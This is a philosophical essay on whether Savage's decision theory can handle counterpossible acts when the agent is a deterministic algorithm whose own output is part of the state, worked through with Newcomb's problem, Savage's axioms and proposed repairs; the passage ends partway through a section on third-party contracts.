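# Counterpossible acts: preferences over acts when the state of the world includes the agent's own decision algorithm

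## Savage's acts, and agents that are algorithms

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and wants. In the best-known version, published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage treated a choice as a function that gives the result the agent would get for each way the world might be. His theory has a rational agent rank every such function, including many that nobody could carry out. Economists and philosophers have mostly accepted this, but it is harder to accept when the agent is an algorithm and the description of the world includes that algorithm's output. Some functions then assign the result of taking two boxes to a world where the agent's algorithm outputs "take one box". Such a function is a *counterpossible act*. Decision theorists disagree about whether anyone can have preferences over counterpossible acts, and about how much of Savage's theory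 is left if nobody can.

### States, consequences and acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) uses "the world" to mean whatever the person is uncertain about, which can be as small as one egg. A *state* is a description of that world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and an *event* is a set of states. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 states, and the event "exactly one egg is rotten" contains twelve of them. The economist Kenneth Arrow tied the idea more closely to choice, saying that anyone who knew the state would know what every available action leads to (quoted in Schipper, 2016, *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*). Schipper adds the usual condition that the agent's actions should not affect which state occurs.

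A *consequence* is a result the agent cares about, such as receiving $1,000. A *Savage act* is any function that assigns one consequence to every state. An *option* is something the agent could choose in the problem as described. Every option determines an act, because choosing it leads to some consequence in each state, but many acts don't correspond to any option.

Savage's example is about making an omelet, and Gaifman and Liu (2015) retell it in *Context-Dependent Utilities*. A cook already has five good eggs in a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten.

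| Option | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Each row is an act. The table has two states and six different consequences, so there are 6² = 36 functions from states to consequences. The cook can perform three of them. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten.

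The agent's *preferences* are a ranking of acts, where f ≽ g means that the agent takes f to be at least as good as g. The agent strictly prefers f to g if f ≽ g but not g ≽ f, and is indifferent between them if both hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers understand a preference as a judgement that explains choices, while many economists identify it with the disposition to choose. The two readings largely agree for the cook's three options, but they may differ for an act that nobody could ever choose.

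Savage then laid down axioms for preferences and proved that anyone who satisfies them has a probability function P over states and a utility function u over consequences such that

f ≽ g if and only if Σₛ P(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ Σₛ P(s)·u(g(s)).

Each sum is an act's expected utility, which is the utility of what the act yields in each state, weighted by the state's probability and added up over all states. P is unique, and u is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. Suppose the cook's utilities are 10 for the six-egg omelet, 9 for the same omelet with a saucer to wash, 7 for the five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, and 0 for no omelet. If the egg is good with probability p, the bowl has expected utility 10p and the saucer 9p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 2p. The cook should prefer the bowl to the saucer when p is above 7/8.

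Savage's proof runs in the opposite direction from that calculation, starting with preferences and deriving probabilities from them. Someone who strictly prefers a prize if a coin lands heads to the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage made this idea a definition, under which event E is at least as probable as event F if and only if the agent weakly prefers staking a good prize on E to staking it on F. Each comparison between two events therefore needs a pair of acts that stake the same prize on them, so deriving probabilities requires preferences over many acts, far more than the three options the cook ranked.

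The simplest way to guarantee enough acts is to require that preferences cover every function from states to consequences. This requirement is called the *rectangular field assumption*, a name the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosopher John Broome. Gaifman and Liu observe that Savage counts every function as an act only in some places, and they find even that "exorbitant". They think a smaller set is enough, though it must still be rich.

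### An agent that is an algorithm

Let the agent be a deterministic algorithm A, which always returns the same output for the same input. Its input is a description of the decision problem and anything the agent has observed, and its output is an option.

"A returns *b* on this input" is a statement about a mathematical function, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336, rather than a report of what a machine did on one occasion. The philosopher Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that which option a given function ranks highest is a mathematical fact, and mathematical facts could not have been otherwise, so if the statement is false, it is impossible. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this is awkward for a theory of choice because a deterministic procedure will select exactly one action, and it is unclear what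 "the actions it could have taken" refers to.

The machine that runs A can print something other than what A returns. A cosmic ray, for example, can strike a circuit so that the machine prints "two boxes" although A returns "one box". Kocurek discusses a similar case in *Counterpossibles*. A student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The computer could malfunction and print the word even though the code is unchanged and the axioms are consistent. So "the machine prints *b*" can be possible when "A returns *b*" is not. Confusing the two makes the problem of counterpossible acts look easier than it is.

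An agent might not know what A returns because it does not know that it is A. As Kocurek remarks, hardly anyone has introspective access to their own decision procedure, and that is ordinary ignorance about how the world happens to be. But an agent with a full printout of its own source code may also not know the output, just as someone who has written down a long multiplication does not yet know the product. The agent would have to work the output out, and deliberating consists in doing that.

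Ignorance of this second sort fits badly into Savage's theory. In a footnote, Savage concedes that a perfectly logical person "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". If A halts, its output is decidable, because running A reveals it. Savage lists the decimal expansion of π among the things a person might be uncertain about, but calls the example a little anomalous, since someone who thought hard enough could work out any digit by logic alone. The 1972 edition also mentions Ian Hacking's 1967 argument that a formal theory could allow for mathematical uncertainty. An agent that is uncertain about its own output therefore already departs from Savage's ideal, even before the question of impossible acts arises.

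### Causal, physical and logical impossibility

Objections to impossible acts are older than the interest in algorithms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, pointed out that theories like Savage's need gambles that may be *causally* impossible, such as one that assigns fine weather tomorrow to the state in which this coin lands heads. Heads today and fine weather tomorrow can occur together, so the gamble is impossible only because the coin toss cannot determine the weather.

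Something is *physically* impossible if it would break a law of nature. A spaceship travelling faster than light is physically impossible, but we can describe a universe with other laws in which it happens. Something is *logically* impossible, in the broad sense that includes mathematics, if it could not happen under any laws of nature. A false statement of the form "A returns *b*" is logically impossible, just like the statement that 6288 and 1048 add up to 7337.

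A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be true if something else were true. A *counterpossible* is a counterfactual whose if-clause cannot be true. One of Kocurek's examples is "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger", since squaring the circle is mathematically impossible. Kocurek also counts metaphysical impossibilities (water being hydrogen peroxide) and conceptual ones (colorless ideas being green), but not merely physical ones. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* uses the term more narrowly, for logically impossible counterfactuals. A conditional that supposes an algorithm returns something other than its actual output is a counterpossible under either definition.

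An algorithm that compares its own possible outputs has to consider counterpossibles. Suppose an agent with two options asks what would happen if its algorithm A returned the first, and what would happen if A returned the second. One of these suppositions is mathematically impossible, and the agent does not yet know which.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version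 in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

| Option | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two theories of rational choice give opposite advice here. Let u(a, s) be the utility of what option a yields in state s. *Evidential decision theory* values an option by

Σₛ P(s | a)·u(a, s),

where P(s | a) is the probability of the state given the news that the agent chooses a. *Causal decision theory* values it by

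Σₛ P(s ‖ a)·u(a, s),

where the double bar, in Kocurek's notation, stands for *imaging*: revising probabilities by asking what would be so if the agent chose a, as opposed to learning that the agent does. If the choice has no causal influence on the state, P(s ‖ a) is just P(s), and that is how Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the causal formula.

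Let utility equal dollars, and let the predictor be equally accurate about both choices. On the evidential formula, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. On the causal formula, let q be the probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

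With these amounts, the evidential formula favors one-boxing as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, far below the 99% in the example. Everitt and colleagues note that when the stakes are high enough, a predictor need only be slightly better than chance, and they suggest that spouses and employers often are. Philosophers have not settled on an answer. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% favored two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

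Savage's formula uses a single P for all acts, so applying it directly to the table above gives the causal verdict. Broome therefore lists Savage's theory among the causal ones. Everitt and colleagues, however, hold that Savage's model does not directly apply to an agent embedded in its environment until someone specifies how the probabilities relate to the actions, which is what the two camps disagree about.

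### Why the output belongs in the state

The states so far are "full" and "empty", with no mention of A. The reason to include A's output as well is that the predictor's forecast depends on it. To forecast a choice, the predictor needs some model of the agent, perhaps a set of notes or a simulation. If the agent is a program, the predictor may have its source code. In the limiting case of a deterministic agent and a perfect model, the agent and the model compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though no signal passes between them.

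A correlation alone would be a weaker reason. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the predictor with an imaginary lesion that makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer. The lesion is correlated with smoking, but it contains no model of the smoker's reasoning, and they deny that it depends on the smoker's decision as the forecast does. Their functional decision theory, which evaluates an algorithm's outputs instead of physical acts, relies on that distinction.

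In the other standard case, an agent and its copy run the same program in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs match Newcomb's table, with the copy's choice in place of the box's contents. Neither choice causes the other, but Soares and Fallenstein stress that one copy cannot cooperate while the other defects. *Cheating Death in Damascus* attributes this link to both running the same algorithm. A model whose only states are "the copy cooperates" and "the copy defects" omits that fact.

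Arrow's standard is that a state should determine the consequences of every action, and here A's output helps determine them. Savage also thought that choosing a larger world over a smaller one does no harm in principle. The modeler therefore writes down *own-output states*, which record what A returns along with everything else. One such state is "A returns one-box, and the opaque box is full". In that state the agent leaves the clear box and collects $1,000,000, but the rectangular field assumption still requires preferences over functions that pay $1,001,000 there.

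## Most acts contradict the state, and Savage's theorem needs them

The number of acts that contradict the state depends on how much the state records. Assume that the agent's money comes only from the boxes, so the possible consequences are $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Assume also that the machine always carries out what A returns, so cosmic rays never interfere.

### Counting the coherent acts

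With only the states "full" and "empty" and four possible payoffs, there are 4² = 16 Savage acts. The agent can get $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 if the box is full, and $0 or $1,000 if it is empty. An act is *coherent* if it assigns to every state a consequence that some option could produce there. Two consequences qualify in each state, so 2 × 2 = 4 of the 16 acts are coherent.

Two of these four acts are the options themselves. The third pays $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full and $1,000 if it is empty, which is what the agent would get by taking only that box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. The fourth follows the reverse rule and pays $1,001,000 if the box is full and $0 if it is empty. The agent cannot follow either rule without seeing into the opaque box, but a helper who could see inside could follow them for the agent. Nobody could carry out the other twelve acts, such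 as the one that pays $1,001,000 whatever the box contains.

Adding A's output to the state gives four states and 4⁴ = 256 acts. The table shows the two options, with italics for amounts that contradict the output at the top of the column.

| Option | A returns one-box, full | A returns one-box, empty | A returns two-box, full | A returns two-box, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | *$1,000,000* | *$0* |
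| Take both boxes | *$1,001,000* | *$1,000* | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each state now fixes a single consequence, so only one of the 256 acts is coherent. It pays $1,000,000, $0, $1,001,000 and $1,000, from left to right, and amounts to "do whatever A returns". This act doesn't help an agent decide, because it doesn't pick between one box and two. Both options are now counterpossible acts, so an agent that refused to consider such acts would have to discard both.

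In general, suppose there are m states and n consequences, and that kₛ consequences are open in state s. There are nᵐ acts, and the number of coherent ones is the product of the kₛ. In own-output states every kₛ is 1, so exactly one act is coherent however many states there are. For example, if the modeler splits the four states according to the results of ten coin tosses, there are 4,096 states and 4⁴⁰⁹⁶ acts, of which only one is coherent.

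Giving the agent more options does not help either. If a bookmaker offered a bet on the contents of the box, new amounts would become possible. But accepting the bet would be part of A's output, so a state that records the output would also record whether A accepts.

### The impossible cells in the dominance argument

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The standard argument for two-boxing is that it dominates one-boxing, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. It is easier to see what this argument relies on if the predictor is perfect, since that rules out two of the four states, those in which the prediction is wrong.

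| Option | A returns one-box, full | A returns two-box, empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | *$0* |
| Take both boxes | *$1,001,000* | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns, but each comparison is between an amount the agent could get and one from an act that contradicts the state. Without the italic cells, each column has only one amount, $1,000,000 in one state and $1,000 in the other. Dominance reasoning compares acts within a state, so it cannot rank the two acts from these amounts.

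The correct payoffs for the italic cells are also unclear. The table holds the contents of the box fixed while changing the choice, but someone could instead hold the predictor's accuracy fixed. Taking both boxes in the first column would then yield $1,000, because an accurate predictor would have left the box empty, and taking one box in the second column would yield $1,000,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing dominates two-boxing, even though only the impossible cells have changed.

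The table for the 99% predictor has four columns, again with one impossible cell in each. If the contents stay fixed, two-boxing does better in every column. If the predictor's success or failure stays fixed, one-boxing does better in the two columns where the predictor is right and two-boxing does better in the other two, so neither act dominates.

A causal decision theorist will reply that the box's contents should stay fixed, since the predictor filled the box before the agent chose. That may be correct, but it is a claim about what would have happened if A had returned something else, which is a counterpossible when A is deterministic. The dominance argument assumes this claim, so it cannot also establish it.

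### Impossible acts and impossible states

Counterpossible acts raise two difficulties that are easy to confuse. An act can contradict a state, for example by paying $1,001,000 in a state where A returns one-box. A state can also be impossible in itself, because it records an output that A never returns.

Suppose A in fact returns one-box. Then the two states in which A returns two-box are mathematically impossible. The single coherent act pays $1,000 in one of them, "A returns two-box, empty". That payment is consistent with the state, even though the state is impossible. Deleting the impossible states does not remove the clashes, because the two remaining states still allow 16 acts, only one of which is coherent.

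In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu separate two ways an idealized agent can be unrealistic, which closely match these difficulties. The agent may have unlimited powers of deduction, like Savage's perfectly logical person, or an unlimited ability to imagine impossible things and weigh them alongside everyday ones. Gaifman and Liu object only to the second. Their own agent has unlimited computing power, so it would give the impossible states probability zero. An agent that still has to work out its own output cannot do that, so it faces impossible states as well as impossible acts.

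### Contradictory acts in ordinary problems

Schipper finds contradictory acts in any decision problem whose states are written out in full, not only in those where an agent reasons about itself. In what he calls the *canonical state space*, each state is a function from actions to consequences, listing what every action would lead to. His example has two actions, owning a firm or not, and two consequences, $100 and $0.

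| Action | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

There are again 16 acts. A coherent act must pay $100 in s₁ and $0 in s₄ but may pay either amount in s₂ and s₃, so four acts are coherent. Neither *constant act* (an act with the same consequence in every state) is coherent, because paying $100 everywhere contradicts s₄ and paying $0 everywhere contradicts s₁. No constant act is coherent in any canonical space with at least two consequences, because for each consequence, some state has no action that leads to it.

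Schipper argues that the modeler can't solve the problem by adding an overlooked action that would earn $100 in s₄, because adding it enlarges the canonical space, which will then include new states where that action fails too. Most decision theorists never encounter the problem because they treat states as labels with no content, which in Schipper's view hides the incoherence without removing it.

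Newcomb's problem has two actions and four consequences, so its canonical space has 4² = 16 states and 4¹⁶ acts, about 4.3 billion. Twelve states allow an act two possible consequences and four allow only one, so 2¹² = 4,096 acts are coherent, or about one in a million. In the state "the box is full", one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, whereas in the state "the predictor is right", two-boxing would yield only $1,000. Canonical states therefore settle the question about the impossible cells only because the answer is part of each state's definition.

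A canonical state lists the consequence of each of the two acts but not which act the agent takes. If the modeler adds A's output to the state, only the consequence that the agent gets remains open. The other consequence is the result of an act that A does not return.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, object to such states for a different reason. They imagine someone who chooses one of two urns and bets on whether a ball drawn from it will be red or black, so four bets are available. A state has to specify the result of a draw from each urn, so there are four states and, with winning and losing as the only outcomes, 16 acts. The person draws from only one urn and never learns which state was true. They argue that ranking every act may be reasonable when the problem comes with a small set of states, but is much more demanding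 when a theorist has constructed the states to cover everything.

*States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes replacing states with "contingencies", which need not resolve all uncertainty, so that preferences stay observable at least in principle. Own-output states are easier to observe than canonical ones, because once the agent has chosen and opened the box, it knows both what A returned and what the box held. However, own-output states leave nothing for different acts to vary.

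### What each axiom uses

An agent might decline to rank the 255 counterpossible acts. The consequences depend on where Savage's proof uses them. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) lists the rectangular field assumption first among the axioms, as a separate postulate.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P0, rectangular field | Preferences cover every function from states to consequences |
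| P1, ordering | The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive |
| P2, sure-thing principle | If two acts agree on some states, what they share there does not affect their ranking |
| P3, state independence | A better consequence remains better given any event that is not null |
| P4, probability principle | Any two events can be compared by staking prizes on them, and the choice of prizes makes no difference |
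| P5, non-triviality | The agent strictly prefers some act to another |
| P6, non-atomicity | The states divide into parts so small that changing an act on one part never reverses a strict preference |

Savage's seventh postulate matters only for acts with infinitely many consequences. With 256 acts, P0 and P1 alone require 32,640 pairwise comparisons, each involving at least one counterpossible act.

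P2 relies on *splicing*, which means making a new act that follows f on some event and g everywhere else. Suppose two acts pay the same amount if the box is empty. Under P2, the agent should rank them by what they pay if it is full, and replacing the shared amount with another should not change the ranking. As Schipper notes, splicing two coherent acts always produces a coherent one. On own-output states, one-boxing and two-boxing are both incoherent, but following one-boxing where A returns one-box and two-boxing where A returns two-box produces the only coherent act. Splicing them the other way round produces an act that contradicts all four states.

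The sure-thing principle is appealing for the same reason as dominance. If one act's consequences are at least as good as another's in every event, and better in one, it should be better overall. Bradley points out that this reasoning is not valid in general, because how probable an action makes its consequences can also matter. The reasoning is valid in Savage's theory only because P0 identifies an act with its list of consequences, so two acts with the same list cannot differ in value.

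P3 relies on constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. Savage's agent prefers one consequence to another if it prefers the constant act that gives the first to the constant act that gives the second. In the own-output table, each constant act is consistent with one state and contradicts the other three.

Bradley argues that constant acts cause trouble well outside Newcomb's problem. He might prefer £100 to a case of wine, but not if inflation is high, so state independence fails for "£100". Describing the consequence more fully, as "£100 when inflation is low", would fix this, but P0 then requires an act that delivers £100-when-inflation-is-low in states where inflation is high. In general, consequences specific enough to satisfy state independence cannot occur in every state. This is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem when the consequences are described as sums of money.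 But if the agent would be annoyed at having left $1,000 behind, the consequence it cares about is "$1,000,000, having left the clear box behind", which is impossible in every state where A returns two-box.

P4 introduces probabilities. To find out whether the agent thinks the box is more likely full than empty, Savage would have it compare an act that yields $1,001,000 if the box is full and $0 if it is empty with an act that yields the reverse. The first act is coherent on the two-state table, but the second is not, because an empty box never yields $1,001,000. No other pair of prizes would work, because no amount is possible with both a full box and an empty one. Savage's test therefore requires incoherent acts even when the state leaves out A's output.

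A partial substitute is to compare the two coherent acts that are not options. One pays $1,001,000 if the box is full and $0 if it is empty, and the other pays $1,000,000 if it is full and $1,000 if it is empty. The first therefore has an extra $1,000 if the box is full, and the second has an extra $1,000 if it is empty. Preferring the first suggests that the agent thinks "full" more likely, provided that an extra $1,000 matters as much to it when it has a million as when it has nothing, which isn't true of most people. Staking the same prize on both events was supposed to avoid this problem. On own-output states even this comparison is impossible, because there is only one coherent act.

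Savage uses P6 to turn a ranking of events into numerical probabilities. P6 cannot hold with only four states, so the modeler has to divide them further, for instance by the results of long runs of coin tosses. The axiom then applies to acts whose consequence on one small part of this division has been replaced by any other, such as $0 in states where A returns one-box and the box is full. Most such replacements break coherence.

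Bradley denies that rationality requires P0, and adds that an agent's preferences can have a numerical representation without it. An agent that ranks only some acts therefore need not be making a mistake, but we can't use Savage's theorem to derive its probabilities from its preferences.

### Restricting the states or the acts

Schipper considers three ways of dealing with incoherent acts and thinks that each of them limits what choices can reveal about beliefs.

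One option is to keep only the states in which every consequence results from some action. In the firm example, s₂ and s₃ remain, and all acts on them are coherent. But the theorist has then assumed that the other states are null, though nothing in the agent's behavior shows that it ignores them.

Schipper demonstrates the risk with Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiment. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on "red" than on "green", but would rather win it on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". With three states, one per color, this pattern violates the sure-thing principle. But suppose a subject suspects that the urn also contains one odd ball, which pays on "red" and on "green or blue" but not on the other two bets. With 30 balls of each color plus the odd one, the four bets are worth, in order, about $34, $33, $67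 and $66. Expected utility then fits the choices, so the violation arose only because the theorist had left out a state.

In Newcomb's problem, no state qualifies under this repair, because two options cannot produce four different consequences in one state. This is true whether or not the state includes A's output.

Another repair keeps all the states but ranks only coherent acts. In the firm example, that leaves four acts and six comparisons, fewer than Savage needs. The framework then also makes some states null regardless of the agent's preferences. When only one consequence is open in a state, as in s₁ and s₄, all coherent acts agree there, so no preference can depend on that state, and it is null by Savage's definition.

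If every act yields the same utility in a state, the state's probability cannot affect the choice of an agent who maximizes expected utility. Schipper accepts this but shows that the probability can affect the choice under some rival theories, such as *maxmin* expected utility, in which an agent uses several probability distributions and judges each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it.

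| Action | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $132 | $0 | −$36 |
| b | $36 | $60 | −$36 |

Let the two distributions be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The lowest expected value is $24 for a and $20 for b, so the agent chooses a. If the theorist deletes s₃ as irrelevant and rescales the probabilities, the figures become $44 and $48, and the agent chooses b.

For own-output states, the repair fails under any theory. Each state has only one open consequence, so every state is null, and P5 also fails because there is only one act to rank. Yet the agent has good reason to care whether it is in "A returns one-box, full" or "A returns two-box, empty", because their payoffs differ by $999,000. Schipper mentions theories, going back to the 1960s, that let the available consequences vary by state, but they all require at least two consequences in each state, which own-output states never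 have.

The last repair is to tolerate incoherent acts, as Savage was willing to do. Schipper compares them to contracts containing a contradiction, which people sign and then fight over in court. He finds the comparison intuitive but does not see how to always set up a choice between such acts, or how to interpret the result.

### Making do with two constant acts

Savage's derivation of utilities assumes a constant act for every consequence, even the cook's six-egg omelet. Gaifman and Liu prove that two of these strange acts are enough, as long as the agent is not indifferent between them and every act under consideration has only finitely many consequences.

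Call the worse constant act c₀ and the better one c₁, and give them utilities 0 and 1. The agent's preferences among bets that pay c₁ on some event and c₀ otherwise yield a probability for each event, by Savage's method. Now take a consequence x that some act produces on an event E of positive probability. Splice that act with c₀, so that the agent gets x on E and c₀ elsewhere. If x is no better than c₁ and no worse than c₀, there is an event B inside E such that the agent is indifferent between the spliced act and a bet paying c₁ on B and c₀ elsewhere. The utility of x is then

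u(x) = P(B) / P(E).

Suppose the sixth egg is good with probability 0.8, and the cook is indifferent between getting a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a bet that pays c₁ with probability 0.6. The omelet then has utility 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the cook never had to imagine a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg. If no event has exactly the right probability, the proof uses events whose probabilities are arbitrarily close to it.

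The theory then no longer covers acts with infinitely many consequences. Gaifman and Liu think this limitation is acceptable, since people choose among finitely many options with finitely many results. They also show that Savage's theory does not need his assumption that events are closed under countable unions, so a countable collection of events is enough.

This is an improvement for ordinary problems, but own-output states still require counterpossible acts. With such states, a coherent constant act exists only if every state fixes the same consequence, and then there is only one. The proof needs two constant acts, so at least one must be counterpossible, and in Newcomb's problem both are. If the two constants are $0 and $1,001,000, splicing them with the two options in every possible way allows three amounts in each of the four states. That gives 3⁴ = 81 acts instead of 256, and 80 of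 them are counterpossible.

An outside offer of a fixed sum instead of the boxes would not supply the two constants. An agent that accepts the sum takes neither one box nor two, so A has returned a third output, and the offer pays nothing in the states where A returns one-box or two-box.

### Beliefs that even a full ranking leaves open

Suppose the agent somehow ranks all 256 acts, and a finer version of the table satisfies every axiom. Savage's theorem then yields a P that is unique only if we evaluate every act with the same probabilities and the same utilities in every state, which preferences alone do not require us to do.

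*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) begins with utilities that vary by state, so that only the product of probability and utility in each state affects the ranking of acts. If P gives "full" and "empty" probability 1/2 each, a theorist can change the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, multiply all utilities by 5/9 when the box is full and by 5 when it is empty, and get the same ranking. Behavior also does not distinguish a state with probability zero from a state where the agent cares equally about every consequence, so a null state could have any probability below 1. If a restriction to coherent acts makes a state null, we therefore cannot infer whether the agent thinks that state could occur.

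The probabilities can also vary with the act. Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen (2016), in *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility*, prove that any preferences satisfying Savage's axioms have infinitely many representations of this kind. Take two states, an act that pays x₁ in the first and a different amount x₂ in the second, and let v be the act's ordinary expected utility. Choose any increasing function f, replace each utility u by f(u), and let the probability of the first state be

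P₁(x) = [f(v) − f(u(x₂))] / [f(u(x₁)) − f(u(x₂))].

The act's new expected utility works out to f(v). Because f is increasing, the acts stay in the same order.

Suppose utility is measured in millions of dollars, "full" has Savage probability 1/2, and f(z) = z². One-boxing has utility 1 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, so v = 0.5 and the formula gives "full" a probability of 0.25. For the impossible act that pays a million dollars only if the box is empty, "full" gets a probability of 0.75. An agent with these beliefs expects bad luck whatever it bets on, but it chooses exactly as a standard Savage agent with a fixed probability of 1/2 would. A concave f, such as a square root, makes the agent an optimist. Dillenberger and colleagues suggest telling these agents apart by also having them choose among lotteries with known probabilities, and assuming they value prizes the same way in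 both settings.

Baccelli goes further and lets the utility function change from one act to the next. In one of his examples, a single Savage agent values one act at 25 and another at 8. A theorist can get the same numbers by evaluating the first act with a square-root utility and the second with a logarithmic one, each with suitable probabilities. Baccelli interprets such cases as ones where the agent believes it can influence the state at some loss to itself, and the loss exactly cancels the benefit.

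These results do not let an evidential decision theorist keep Savage's axioms, even though evidential decision theory also uses different probabilities for different options. The alternative representations all preserve Savage's ranking, and on the states "full" and "empty" that ranking puts two-boxing first for anyone who prefers more money. Probabilities that vary with the act while utilities stay fixed usually violate the axioms, as Baccelli notes, and the evidential probabilities violate them here.

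However, the evidential probabilities have an advantage on own-output states. Given that the agent takes one box, every state in which A returns two-box has probability zero, so the impossible amounts drop out of the sum and we don't need to specify them. Jeffrey–Bolker theory, which gives up Savage's separation of acts from states, builds on this feature.

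## What a preference over an impossible act could mean

Before giving up Savage's acts, we should check whether ranking the contradictory ones could make sense. Savage thought it could, and said so when a colleague called some of his acts nonsense.

### Savage's reply to Aumann

In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, Aumann (1987) gave the example of an act under which you get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise. According to Schipper, who quotes both this letter and Savage's reply, Savage found the act "fanciful" but not nonsensical, and was willing to accept such acts until something better came along. He could even contemplate that a lady "dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband".

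Aumann's act gives you sunshine, but in Savage's version you *experience* sunshine, which a good enough illusion could produce while it rains. Similarly, "dies medically" leaves open the possibility of a resurrection. In both cases, Savage describes the state loosely enough that the consequence could occur in it if something extraordinary happened. If the state were "it rains and nobody experiences sunshine", the consequence would contradict it.

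Savage's defence works for acts that are only causally impossible, like Broome's gamble that assigns fine weather to a coin landing heads. Broome says that setting up a gamble means altering causal relations, so to rank an impossible gamble a person has to imagine someone offering it to her. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that makes a coin flip determine whether there is a nuclear attack. We can consistently describe a world where coins control the weather or nuclear attacks.

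A miracle could also help in Newcomb's problem, though this is less obvious. The state "A returns one-box, full" conflicts with the payoff $1,001,000 only because we assumed that the machine always carries out what A returns and that money comes only from the boxes. A cosmic ray could make the machine take both boxes even though A returns one-box, or a stranger could give the agent the extra $1,000. Either event would get the agent its $1,001,000, and both are easier to imagine than raising the dead.

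But A still returns one-box in both stories. No miracle can change that, because the output of a deterministic algorithm is a mathematical fact. Savage's defence therefore explains how the agent could end up with the money, but not how A could have had a different output, which an agent deciding between one box and two has to suppose.

A preference over counterpossible acts might still mean something less ambitious: an exercise of imagination, an attitude to a deal with a third party or to a contract that contradicts itself, or a disposition to choose.

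### Imagining the act

The agent could, as Broome describes, imagine being offered the two rows of the own-output table. If the agent only has to imagine lists of amounts, ranking them is easy, and anyone who wants money prefers the two-boxing row because it pays $1,000 more in every state. The agent could rank all 256 acts this way.

However, the agent wants to know how many boxes to take, and this ranking helps only if taking both boxes would pay what is on the higher list. Someone with the same tastes and an equally good imagination who holds a perfect predictor's accuracy fixed, instead of the contents of the box, will write lists on which one-boxing pays more, and will rank it first. An agent can form preferences between lists by imagining them, but can't find out that way which list belongs to which option.

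Hammond (1997), in *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains*, instead asks the agent to imagine choosing how probable the states are. He lets each state keep its own consequences because, he argues, it makes no sense to assume the same consequences in every state when there is a risk of death.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent could compare two such choices. One gives a 99% chance of "A returns one-box, full" and a 1% chance of "A returns one-box, empty". The other gives a 99% chance of "A returns two-box, empty" and a 1% chance of "A returns two-box, full". If utility equals dollars, the first is worth $990,000 and the second $11,000. The evidential formula gives the same values, and each payoff is consistent with the state it is paired with.

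This comparison shows the agent's utilities, but not how probable it thinks the states are. Schipper also rules out Hammond's theory for states with a single consequence, which include own-output states. Some of the impossibility also remains, because the agent has to imagine that the probability of a mathematical fact can be set.

### Paying the difference

A rich third party could make all 256 acts real. If an act assigns the amount f(s) to a state s in which the agent would otherwise end up with c(s), the third party pays the agent f(s) − c(s), or collects the difference if it is negative. The third party only needs to know what A returned and what the box contained, and both are known once the agent has opened the box.

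Two simple contracts produce the two rows that we want to compare.

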